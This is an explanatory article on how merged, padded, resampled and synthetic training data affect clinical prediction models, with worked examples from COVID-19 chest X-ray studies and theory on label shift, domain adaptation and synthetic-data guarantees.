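# Training on merged, resampled or synthetic data and performance on real clinical cases

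## How clinical training data are assembled and how transfer to real patients is measured

A clinical prediction model estimates, from a patient's images or records, the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. These models range from regression equations with a handful of variables to neural networks that take in a whole X-ray. Developers train them on past cases whose outcomes are known. Ideally those cases would be a sample of the patients on whom doctors will later use the model. In practice, developers often pool images from unrelated hospitals, borrow healthy subjects from another project, repeat or discard cases until the classes are the same size, or generate patients with software. Many published studies have tested models only on the resulting collection, which does not show whether they work on real patients.

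### Why developers build such collections

Researchers usually merge, resample or synthesize clinical data because they have too few real cases. A hospital may see a rare disease only a few times a year, and a new disease is rare everywhere at first. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) explain in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* that a neural network that reads a whole image has orders of magnitude more adjustable parameters than a model built on a few measurements, and may need far more data. The smallest of the nine public COVID-19 X-ray datasets that they judged well enough documented to analyse held images of only 71 patients.

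Labeling also costs money. *UMLF-COVID* reports that two physicians graded the images in one widely used set of pneumonia X-rays, and another expert then checked the grades. Privacy law is another constraint. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues point to a conflict between documenting a dataset thoroughly and protecting the people in it. Much of the appeal of synthetic patients is that their records describe no actual person and so seem to avoid this conflict.

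Training data can also be imbalanced, with far more examples of one class than another. *Deep-COVID* (2020) used about 200 X-rays with COVID-19 and 5,000 without. A model that always answered "no COVID-19" would be right on about 96% of them but would miss every case, and training on such data can push a model towards that answer.

### Merging, padding, resampling and synthesis

A merged dataset combines datasets that different institutions collected separately, or for different purposes. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) combined 1,579 normal X-rays and 1,485 viral pneumonia X-rays from two public collections with COVID-19 images from elsewhere. Merging can cause problems when diagnosis is correlated with source, which is known as source-label confounding. If every hospital contributes both sick and healthy patients in similar proportions, knowing the hospital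 does not help to guess the diagnosis.

Padding, which means filling out a small or missing class with cases from another source or with copied or generated ones, causes this very easily. The standard example dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers had a few hundred X-rays of infected adults and needed images of people without the disease. Many used a collection that Kermany and colleagues had published in 2018. *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* counts 5,856 images in it, of which 1,583 are normal and the rest show bacterial or viral pneumonia. All of them show children aged one to five from Guangzhou, China.

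Sekeroglu and Ozsahin (2020), in *Detection of COVID-19 from Chest X-Ray Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took their 225 COVID-19 images from a group with an average age of 58.8 and all of their 1,583 normal and 4,292 pneumonia images from the children's collection. They reported a mean accuracy of 98.50%. But a network that had learned only to tell a toddler's chest from a 59-year-old's might have scored about as well, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the network detected disease or age. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, thought it likely that networks in studies of this type detected age, since they can learn the size of ribs and lungs. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

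*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that 16 used the children's images as controls, commonly without mentioning the children's ages. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, who looked at 201 peer-reviewed papers, found that this was the most frequently used non-COVID set. Developers may have left out the ages partly because the public copy does not specify them, as *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* points out, so a developer had to notice that the images came from a paediatric hospital. The copy had lost some of its provenance, the record of where, when, how and from whom the data were collected and what happened to them afterwards. Papers also differ on the size of the set. Sekeroglu and Ozsahin used 5,875 images from it, while *UMLF-COVID* gives a total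 of 5,663. The damage is hard to repair later, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues knew of no remedy for the extreme case in which one class contains only adults and the other only children.

Resampling changes the proportions of the classes by repeating, dropping or interpolating cases. *Early Screening of SARS-CoV-2 by Intelligent Analysis of X-Ray Images* (2020) used 288 COVID-19 images from 62 patients and only a small part of a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health, so that each of its four classes had 288 images, 1,152 in all. One image in four therefore showed COVID-19, which suited training but did not reflect the proportion at any particular clinic.

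Developers can also enlarge the small class. The best-known method for tables of patient records is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which picks a case from the small class, finds similar cases in that class, and creates a new case somewhere on the line between the first case and one of the others. Given two patients with the disease, one aged 60 with a systolic blood pressure of 150 and one aged 70 with 130, SMOTE might add a third aged 65 with 140. The method assumes that a patient with these values would have the disease, although nobody has examined one.

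Synthetic data are records, images or text produced by a simulator or a generative model, and no single case comes from a real patient. For instance, a developer with 225 COVID-19 X-rays could train a generative adversarial network on them and add 1,000 artificial ones. In such a network, one part generates images while the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* groups generated images with flipped and rotated copies of real ones as remedies for scarce and uneven data, but only the copies show real patients. Ben Ahmed and colleagues made ten versions of each training X-ray by flipping it and turning it a few degrees, and all ten still showed a real patient's lungs. A generated image shows what the generator learned from its own training data, including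 any mistakes. In synthetic-only training, the developer trains a model on synthetic cases alone and then tests it on real ones.

The categories overlap because SMOTE resamples data by creating synthetic cases, and developers can enlarge a dataset with generated images. Most of the COVID-19 datasets above involve at least two of these practices.

### Internal and external validation

Any model can look good on the cases used to train it, because with enough adjustable parameters it will fit chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) took the records of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days, and predicted death from four clinical variables and ten variables of random noise. They fitted the model to samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and scored each version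 on the same patients it was trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815. The versions fitted to small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average their scores were far too high.

Internal validation guards against this by testing on held-out cases from the same sources as the training data. The developer may set some cases aside at random or use k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k groups, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each group has been the test set once. Sekeroglu and Ozsahin used eight groups. Internal validation cannot detect source-label confounding, because the held-out cases share it. In Sekeroglu and Ozsahin's padded set, every test image without COVID-19 came from a child, as in the training data.

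External validation uses cases from a source not used in training. According to Collins and colleagues, it can test whether a result is reproducible in patients much like the original ones, or whether the model is transportable to a different population or setting. The difference between internal and external performance is called the generalization gap, and it can be very large. In one COVID-19 experiment by Ben Ahmed and colleagues, the score fell from 1.00 internally to 0.38 externally, which is worse than chance.

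An intermediate design for merged data is internal-external cross-validation, in which the developer leaves out one whole hospital or dataset at a time. It works well if every source contains both sick and healthy patients, but it fails on a set like Sekeroglu and Ozsahin's, because leaving out the children's collection removes every case without COVID-19.

Most early COVID-19 studies did not test their models on external data. Of the 61 papers in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, 47 had only internal validation. Thirteen claimed an external test, but one of those was mistaken because its "external" dataset included both of the datasets used to train the model. This is data leakage, where information from the test cases reaches the training process and inflates the result.

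Even a genuine external test measures performance only on the kinds of people it includes. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of UK Biobank, a large research cohort restricted to people aged 40 to 69. A good result there doesn't show how a model performs on anyone younger or older. For similar reasons, Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "validated model". Performance varies between places and over time, so no study can establish that a model is valid everywhere.

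### What the scores measure

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The external test covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. A common cut-off for ADNEX is 10%, at or above which the surgeon plans a more extensive operation. At that cut-off, the model classified 578 women as high-risk, of whom 414 had malignant tumours and 164 had benign ones. Of the 316 women classified as low-risk, 296 had benign tumours and 20 had malignant ones.

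Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Lowering the cut-off for flagging someone raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so the model detects more cancers but also produces more false alarms.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. For ADNEX it was 0.91. The AUC needs no cut-off and depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although using the model would then mean advising against extensive surgery even for a woman at extremely high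 risk.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. ADNEX underestimated risk, as the women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Good overall agreement can also hide errors at particular levels of risk. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its AUC was 0.81 and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but the model overestimated the risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%.

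### The same test at two prevalences

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition, and it affects how likely a person who tests positive is to have it. Suppose a clinic gives 1,000 people a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 50 |
| People without it | 500 | 950 |
| True positives (90% of those with it) | 450 | 45 |
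| False positives (10% of those without it) | 50 | 95 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 450 of 500 = 90% | 45 of 140 = 32% |

The test has not changed, but two out of three positive results are now wrong because healthy people so outnumber sick ones. The share in the last row is the positive predictive value, which is the figure that matters to a patient who has just tested positive. *Deep-COVID* reported 98% sensitivity at about 90% specificity. Applied to its own mix of 200 images with the disease and 5,000 without, those rates would give 196 true positives and 500 false ones, so only 28% of the positive results would be correct.

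When a developer balances the classes and then tests on the balanced set, the middle column of the table applies, but the right-hand column may well apply in the clinic. A model trained on data where half the cases are sick will also tend to overstate risk where few patients are. A simple formula corrects this if only the proportions have changed, but usually other things have changed too. The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, although both can vary with the kind of patient. Public COVID-19 images came partly from journal articles, which probably favour severe or unusual cases, so a model may miss a larger share of mild cases than its published sensitivity suggests.

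### Ranking, risk and benefit

Reports on medical AI often conflate whether a model ranks patients correctly, whether its predicted risks are accurate, and whether using it helps anyone. AUC measures the ranking, and calibration measures the accuracy of the risks. Neither shows whether using the model helps, and Van Calster and colleagues explicitly reject the inference that a model can aid decisions because it has good discrimination (their term for ranking) and good calibration.

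Net benefit, the measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, accounts for the harm of errors by counting true positives and subtracting false positives, which are weighted according to the cut-off. A cut-off of 10% for ADNEX means that surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. The model's net benefit is then (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. For a surgeon who ignores the model and operates extensively on every woman, it is (434 − 460/9) / 894, or 0.43. So a model with an AUC of 0.91 gains the equivalent of between one and two true positives per 100 women. Half of these women had cancer and the surgeons were willing to accept many false positives, which left little room to improve on operating extensively on everyone. Conversely, Riley and colleagues point out that a miscalibrated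 model may still be clinically useful, as it would be if its errors moved few patients across the cut-off.

Net benefit is calculated from records, so it does not show whether patients fare better. That depends on whether doctors consult the model, believe it and act differently because of it, which can only be tested by comparing care with and without the model. Collins and colleagues place such intervention studies after validation. Few models get that far. The researchers cite more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 alone, and report that very few prediction models of any kind are in routine clinical use.

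## What theory says about learning from the wrong distribution

Most guarantees in machine learning theory assume that training cases and future cases come from the same distribution, so that every combination of findings and diagnosis is equally common in both. If that holds and there are enough cases, a model's error on held-out data will be close to its error on future patients. Merged, resampled and synthetic datasets can all violate this assumption, with very different consequences. Resampling can change the class proportions, which is easy to correct under the right conditions. Merging can produce a dataset in which the hospital a case came from predicts the diagnosis, and adding more data of the same kind will not fix that. The effect of synthetic data depends largely on which patients the generator leaves out.

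### When the hospital gives away the diagnosis

Suppose hospital A supplies 500 X-rays of people with a disease and hospital B supplies 500 of people without it. The hospitals use different machines, which leave visible traces in the images. A classifier that detects the disease would get every image right, but so would one that labels an image "disease" whenever it finds traces of A's machine. Testing on 200 held-out images would not distinguish the two classifiers, nor would collecting 50,000 more images from each hospital in the same way, because both classifiers would get all of those right too.

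*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the ε-optimal set as all the functions a learner could choose whose average error on the training distribution is at most ε. If ε is 1%, any two classifiers in the set disagree on at most 2% of cases from that distribution. Held-out cases from the same distribution therefore give almost no reason to prefer one to the other, and the classifier that detects the disease is not identifiable from the data.

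The two classifiers perform differently at a third hospital, C, where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The disease detector still works. If C has the same machine as A, the source detector flags all 1,000 patients, giving 900 false alarms and 10% accuracy. If C has the same machine as B, it flags nobody and misses all 100 sick patients, yet its accuracy is 90%. Its AUC is 0.5 in both cases because it gives every patient the same answer.

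The data do not determine which classifier training will produce, so the outcome depends on the network and the training procedure. Lee and colleagues note that standard training tends to pick the most salient features, and a letter in the corner of an X-ray may well be more salient than faint haze in the lungs. In their medical example, a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A network can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in need of a diagnosis. Shortcuts can therefore arise without merging, although merging is a very reliable way to create them.

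A few counterexamples in the training data do not remove the problem. Suppose 95% of A's patients are sick and 5% of B's are, the disease looks the same at both hospitals, and the lungs in an image from A have an appearance ten times as likely in healthy people as in sick ones. The lungs reduce the odds of disease at A from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%. The best possible model for this merged set would therefore classify the patient as sick. At a hospital with A's machine and a prevalence of 10%, the probability of disease given the same image is about 1%.

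### Why hiding the source does not help

An obvious response is to stop the model from using an image's source. Domain-adversarial training does this with two networks. The first turns each image into a list of features, and the second predicts the hospital from those features. Training penalises the first network when the second predicts correctly. If it works, the features have the same distribution at every hospital.

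If all of A's patients are sick and all of B's are healthy, however, the hospital and the diagnosis are the same variable, so features that carry no information about the hospital carry none about the diagnosis. Real haze in the lungs would identify hospital A, and the procedure would train the model to ignore it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) conclude in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that this rules out unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of methods, for COVID-19 datasets that take all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another.

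The conflict persists in a milder form whenever the proportions differ. Suppose half of A's patients are sick but only 5% of B's, and a method has made the features identically distributed at both. Any classifier that uses those features must flag the same share of patients at each hospital. If it makes no mistakes at A, it flags 50% of patients at both hospitals and so misclassifies at least 45% of B's. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a similar lower bound on the combined error of any method that learns such features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that with perfectly matched features and no error in one domain, the error in the other exceeds half the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of class proportions, a measure of difference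 that runs from 0 to 1 in bits. In this example that bound is only about 10%, much weaker than the 45% found by counting directly.

Equal proportions do not make the method safe either. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, cases in one domain lie evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while cases in the other lie evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. Half the cases in each domain are positive, and the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies them all correctly. Shifting the first domain up by 1 and the second down by 1 makes them match perfectly, since both then fill the interval from 0 to 1. But a value of 0.7 is now positive if it came from the first domain and negative if it came from the second. Any rule is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*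 (2019) makes the related point that the label must remain predictable from the features that are kept, and gives examples in which ordinary training does better than matching.

A case that breaks the link between source and diagnosis does help. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, where a single labelled cow in a desert shows whether a classifier has learned animals or backgrounds. At a hospital C with A's machine, one healthy patient would rule out the pure source detector. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs. Each output must fit the labelled training images, but the outputs' predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting must be as independent as possible, which encourages them to use different features. The developer then labels a few images on which the outputs disagree and keeps the output that does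 best. On tasks where a spurious feature predicted the training label perfectly, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

This takes few resources, but it needs images from the place where doctors will use the model, and it can only choose among the classifiers that training has found. External validation is similarly limited because it exposes only the shortcuts that fail at the hospital tested. If C also images its sick patients lying in bed and its healthy ones standing up, a classifier that detects posture will pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good external result may still rest partly on shortcuts, because networks in their study could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside data.

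### When only the proportions are wrong

Resampling one hospital's records is a milder fault. If the developer only repeats or drops cases at random, the proportions of sick and healthy patients change, but the distribution of findings within each class stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, and many authors call it label shift.

The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. For a patient with findings *x*,

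odds of disease = [P(*x* | sick) / P(*x* | healthy)] × [P(sick) / P(healthy)]

The first bracket measures how much more common the findings are among the sick than among the healthy, and it is the same in the training data and the clinic. The second bracket, the prior odds, is what resampling changed. Dividing the clinic's equation by the training set's leaves

real odds = model odds × (real prior odds / training prior odds)

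Suppose the developer balanced the classes at 50% and the clinic's prevalence is 5%. The training prior odds are then 1, and the real prior odds are 5/95, or 1/19. A prediction of 80% means odds of 4. Multiplying by 1/19 gives corrected odds of 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

| Prediction of the balanced model | Real risk at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
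| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

The correction keeps patients in the same order, so the AUC is the same whether or not it is applied. But without it, a doctor who acts on a predicted risk of 10% would be acting on a real risk of 0.6%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive the same adjustment for clinical use in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They note that developers intentionally train many medical scores on data with more balanced classes than the scores will be used on in practice.

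### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the first bracket stays constant between the training data and the clinic, and often it does not. For the earlier test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the formula correctly gives a 32% risk after a positive result at 5% prevalence. But if the training cases were severe and the clinic's are mild, and the test detects only 45% of the mild cases, the real risk is 19%. Padding distorts the first bracket far more. A network trained on adults with COVID-19 and toddlers without it might give a healthy adult a 99% risk, and correcting for a prevalence of 5% lowers that only to 84%. SMOTE's interpolated patients can also change the first bracket somewhat.

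The model's outputs must also be accurate probabilities for the population it trained on. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibrating first. Suppose a network outputs 99.9% for a group of patients of whom 90% are sick in the balanced data. The formula converts the 99.9% to 98%, but the correct figure for the clinic is 32%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a classifier perfectly calibrated on the training population needs the correction once the proportions change.

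The correction also requires knowing the clinic's prevalence. In the 80% example, the corrected risk is 7.5% if the prevalence is 2%, and 31% if it is 10%. Prevalence can change quickly, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when the predictions of a classifier trained beforehand should change. Researchers can estimate the new proportions from unlabelled cases, and *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* reports an example in which estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones. Flores and colleagues instead score models on their average performance over a plausible range of prevalences, to avoid having to choose one figure.

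The formula suits diseases that cause the findings, as pneumonia causes haze on an X-ray, but it does not suit every prediction of future events from risk factors. Suppose a model predicts death within ten years from age, and a town's population grows older. More people die, but the risk at each age stays the same, so the predictions are still right. Adjusting them for the higher death rate would count the ageing twice. *Shift Happens* calls this situation covariate shift.

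### What a generator leaves out

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study models trained only on synthetic cases. They assume that real and synthetic cases follow the same labelling rule, so an image with given content is equally likely to be positive whether it is real or generated. Whether this training works then depends on how much of the real population the generator covers, and they distinguish three situations.

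The most favourable situation is absolute continuity, in which the generator has some chance of producing every kind of case that occurs in reality, though the proportions may be wrong. If no type of patient is more than ten times as common in the clinic as in the synthetic data, the model's excess error on real patients (its error beyond that of the best possible classifier) is at most ten times its excess error on synthetic ones. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees still hold under absolute continuity. Up to a constant, the excess error stays below √(ε + *r*), where ε reflects how badly the chosen type of model fits the true rule even at its best, and *r* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number *n* of synthetic cases grows.

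Under partial singularity, the generator never produces some of the cases that occur in reality. For example, 10% of a clinic's patients might have a pacemaker, while the generator never produces a patient with one. A flexible enough model can then be nearly perfect on synthetic patients and wrong about nearly everyone with a pacemaker. No test on synthetic data, however large, can reveal this failure, because the model differs from a good one only on patients the generator never produces.

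Full singularity means that the two populations do not overlap, even if they look alike. For example, every generated image might carry a faint pattern that no real image has. A classifier that relied on this pattern, much as the source detector relied on the traces of hospital A's machine, could be right on all synthetic images and wrong on all real ones. Odunlami and colleagues show that this worst case stays just as bad however close the synthetic images are to real ones in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which one would have to alter cases to turn one population into the other.

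These results concern classifiers that exist but that ordinary training may never find. Odunlami and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even under full singularity, provided neither the model's log-odds nor the true log-odds can change abruptly between similar cases. Suppose the model classifies a synthetic case correctly, with log-odds of 2 where the true log-odds are 1, and neither can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. The model's answer cannot change within 0.5 units of that case and the true answer cannot change within 0.25, so the model must be right about every real case within 0.25 units. Its excess error is then at most the probability that a real patient falls outside all such neighbourhoods. Nobody knows the true log-odds in a clinical application, so the guarantee explains why synthetic training can work but does not give a hospital an error bound it can rely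 on.

The assumption of a shared labelling rule is more doubtful in medicine than in most fields. If a developer prompts a generator for an X-ray with COVID-19 and the image shows healthy lungs, the synthetic label is wrong and none of these guarantees applies.

### Cats, bears and synthetic test scores

Odunlami and colleagues tested which situation is realistic using 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A language model that can read images wrote a caption for each photograph, and four current image generators produced 32,200 new pictures from the captions. A classifier could tell real from generated images with almost perfect accuracy, although many generated images looked photorealistic. Perfect separation is mathematically equivalent to full singularity. A finite test cannot prove full singularity, but the result suggests that these generators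 miss much of the real distribution.

The researchers then deliberately trained a bad classifier, using correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with reversed labels. Its error was 99.25% on real images but no more than 0.5% on synthetic ones, so anyone choosing a model by its synthetic score would have rated it highly.

Ordinary training gave much better results. The researchers trained 90 network architectures from 14 families on synthetic images alone, and those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. For the best of the four generators, synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variance in real error. The researchers still call synthetic test error "an unreliable proxy for real performance".

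Both findings can be true, because a correlation depends on the order and spacing of the errors and depends little on their size. If three models had synthetic errors of 2%, 4% and 6% and real errors of 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation would be perfect, but a buyer who expected an error of 2% would get 20%. The 90 architectures also ranged from very simple networks to modern ones, and a correlation is usually weaker among models of similar quality, which are the ones developers have to choose between. So a synthetic score may help to discard poor designs, but it cannot replace a test on real cases, especially in medicine, which this experiment did not cover.

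A simpler simulation shows why the location of the gap matters. The researchers gradually moved a cloud of synthetic points away from the real ones. When the cloud crossed the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error jumped to the level of guessing. Partway through this move, some training runs still did as well as possible while others did no better than chance. Moving the cloud along the boundary instead kept both classes in the data, and the typical error stayed well below chance even after the synthetic and real points no longer overlapped.

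### How much synthetic data to add

Most developers have some real cases and want to know how many synthetic ones to add. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, analyse a model that gives weight λ to the synthetic data and 1 − λ to the real data. In simplified notation, and up to constant factors, their bound on the expected error on real cases is

lowest possible error + λ × *W* + (1 − λ) × *S*

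Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic cases, and *S* is instability, or how much the fitted model depends on which real cases were sampled. Adding synthetic data makes the model more stable but biases it towards the generator's errors. The model's error therefore follows a U-shape, first falling and then rising as synthetic data is added. If the generator is perfect, *W* is zero and the best weight is 1, which means using as much synthetic data as possible.

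For kernel regression, a method that fits smooth curves, they also derive the best number *M* of synthetic cases for *N* real ones:

*M* ∝ (1 + σ²/*D*)^(4*r*/(16*r*+1)) × *N*^((12*r*+1)/(16*r*+1))

Here σ² is the noise in the real outcomes, *D* is the discrepancy between the generator and the truth, and *r* describes how smooth the problem is. The best number of synthetic cases rises with the noise in the real data and falls as the generator gets worse. For large *r* the exponents approach 1/4 and 3/4, so with sixteen times as many real cases, the best number of synthetic cases is only eight times as large.

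Shidani and colleagues tested the theory by training a model to outline lesions on brain MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis, from an archive of over 200,000 scans. They used 100 real scans for training and 20 for validation, and added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic images for each real one. Validation loss followed the predicted U-shape and was lowest at about two synthetic images per real one, whereas adding real scans kept improving the result. The generator made each image by removing noise in 600 steps. When the researchers stopped it up to 300 steps early, the U became sharper and the best ratio fell.

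The formula's apparent success in predicting a best ratio of 1.958 depends on the units of the pixel values. After the usual normalisation, the same formula gives 0.12, or about one synthetic image for every eight real ones. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the U-shape than for the formula.

The generator had trained on all the remaining scans from the same imaging contractor, so the synthetic images could contain information from a large real archive. A hospital with only 100 scans would not have such an archive and might not get the same result. The validation scans also came from that contractor, so this was internal validation.

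In a second experiment, the real training scans came from one contractor, and the synthetic scans imitated those of another, which also supplied the test scans. Good synthetic images improved performance considerably. When the synthetic images were noisy, adding more real scans from the first contractor could work better. As a rule of thumb, Shidani and colleagues suggest one to two synthetic images per real one if the generator is good, including when the hospital changes.

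### What is left to experiment

None of these results predicts how a particular network will do at a particular hospital. The identifiability argument doesn't determine which classifier training will produce, and researchers can only find out by training networks on merged data and testing them elsewhere, as they have done with chest X-rays and breast MRI. Whether the prior-odds correction is good enough depends on how similar sick patients are from one clinic to the next, and researchers have to measure the harm from leaving it out on actual patient records. For synthetic data, Odunlami and colleagues concede that nobody can rigorously verify the favourable case in practice. They also don't explain why ordinary networks do so much better than the worst case, which makes it hard to know when those networks will start to do worse.

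## Experiments on merged and padded datasets

Most experiments on merged training data use chest X-rays, because several hospitals have published large collections of them. Researchers train a network on images from two or more sources and compare its scores in internal and external validation. A lower external score shows that something the network learned did not transfer. To find out what, some researchers have also edited the images, or changed the mix of sources while keeping the network the same.

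### Pneumonia at three hospital systems, 2018

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays. They knew of no earlier study that had tested such networks on X-rays from other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

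A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. But a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. About 91% of the combined dataset's pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of its images without pneumonia came from NIH. So in nearly three-quarters of the pairs made up of one image with pneumonia and one without, knowing the hospital was enough to rank the pneumonia image higher. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital removes this advantage.

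| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When tested on each hospital's images separately, the pooled network was essentially no better than one trained only on that hospital's images. Much of its 0.931 score therefore came from telling NIH and Mount Sinai apart, which is easy. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

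Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by controlling the disease rates. They drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. In one cohort, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In the others, the rates were 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, or 9.9% and 0.1%. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as internally. With rates of 9% and 1%, the internal score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The cohorts were designed to differ only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals, so this is good evidence that a network can learn to use the hospital as a cue from unequal rates alone. However, the Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the external scores are imprecise.

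The networks were also poorly calibrated at the other hospital. A plot of observed frequency against predicted risk should have a slope of 1, but the slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. Such errors would be expected from networks that apply one hospital's prevalence to another.

### COVID-19 images with one source per class, 2020 and 2021

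The problem was more extreme in some COVID-19 datasets. DeGrave and colleagues used the same approach as several published COVID-19 models, combining 408 COVID-19 images from journal articles and websites with 112,120 NIH images of people without the disease. Their network did very well on held-out images from this set but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

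The researchers considered several other explanations for the gap. Simpler models showed the same gap, although they might have had less capacity to pick up irrelevant detail. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because many Spanish images had a positive label only because of a laboratory test, so the images in journal articles might have shown more obvious disease.

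The researchers edited the images to find out what the network was using. Radiographers place a letter on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the two sources. Giving a negative image the letter from a COVID-19 image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image, which imitates a difference in how the two sources positioned patients, also raised the odds. These edits are stronger evidence than a heat map of the regions that matter to a network because they change one feature and measure the effect, but they do not show how much of the network's accuracy came from the letters. The researchers also trained a generative network to turn negative images into positive ones. It changed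 the lungs in medically sensible ways as well as changing letters and borders, so the data contained real signs of disease along with the shortcuts.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried to remove the obvious cues before training by keeping only frontal views and cropping each image to the lungs to exclude dates, letters and arrows. The AUC of their network, trained on COVID-19 images from Hannover and pneumonia images from NIH, still fell from 1.00 to 0.38, as mentioned earlier.

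An AUC of 0.38 means that in a randomly chosen pair of one COVID-19 patient and one pneumonia patient from the new sources, the pneumonia patient has the higher COVID-19 score 62% of the time. The network was still responding to something that differed between the two groups, but the difference was now reversed. This could happen if, for example, Hannover's images were darker than NIH's, while the new COVID-19 images were lighter than the new pneumonia images. Reversing every prediction would raise the AUC to 0.62, but a hospital would have to test the network on its own labelled patients to know that it should do this.

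Taking both classes from the same region helped only a little. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used two collections from Valencia prepared by the same team, and the AUC was 0.96 internally but 0.63 on unseen sources. DeGrave and colleagues trained on the same two collections and also found a large gap. The collections still differed, since the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and they dated from different periods.

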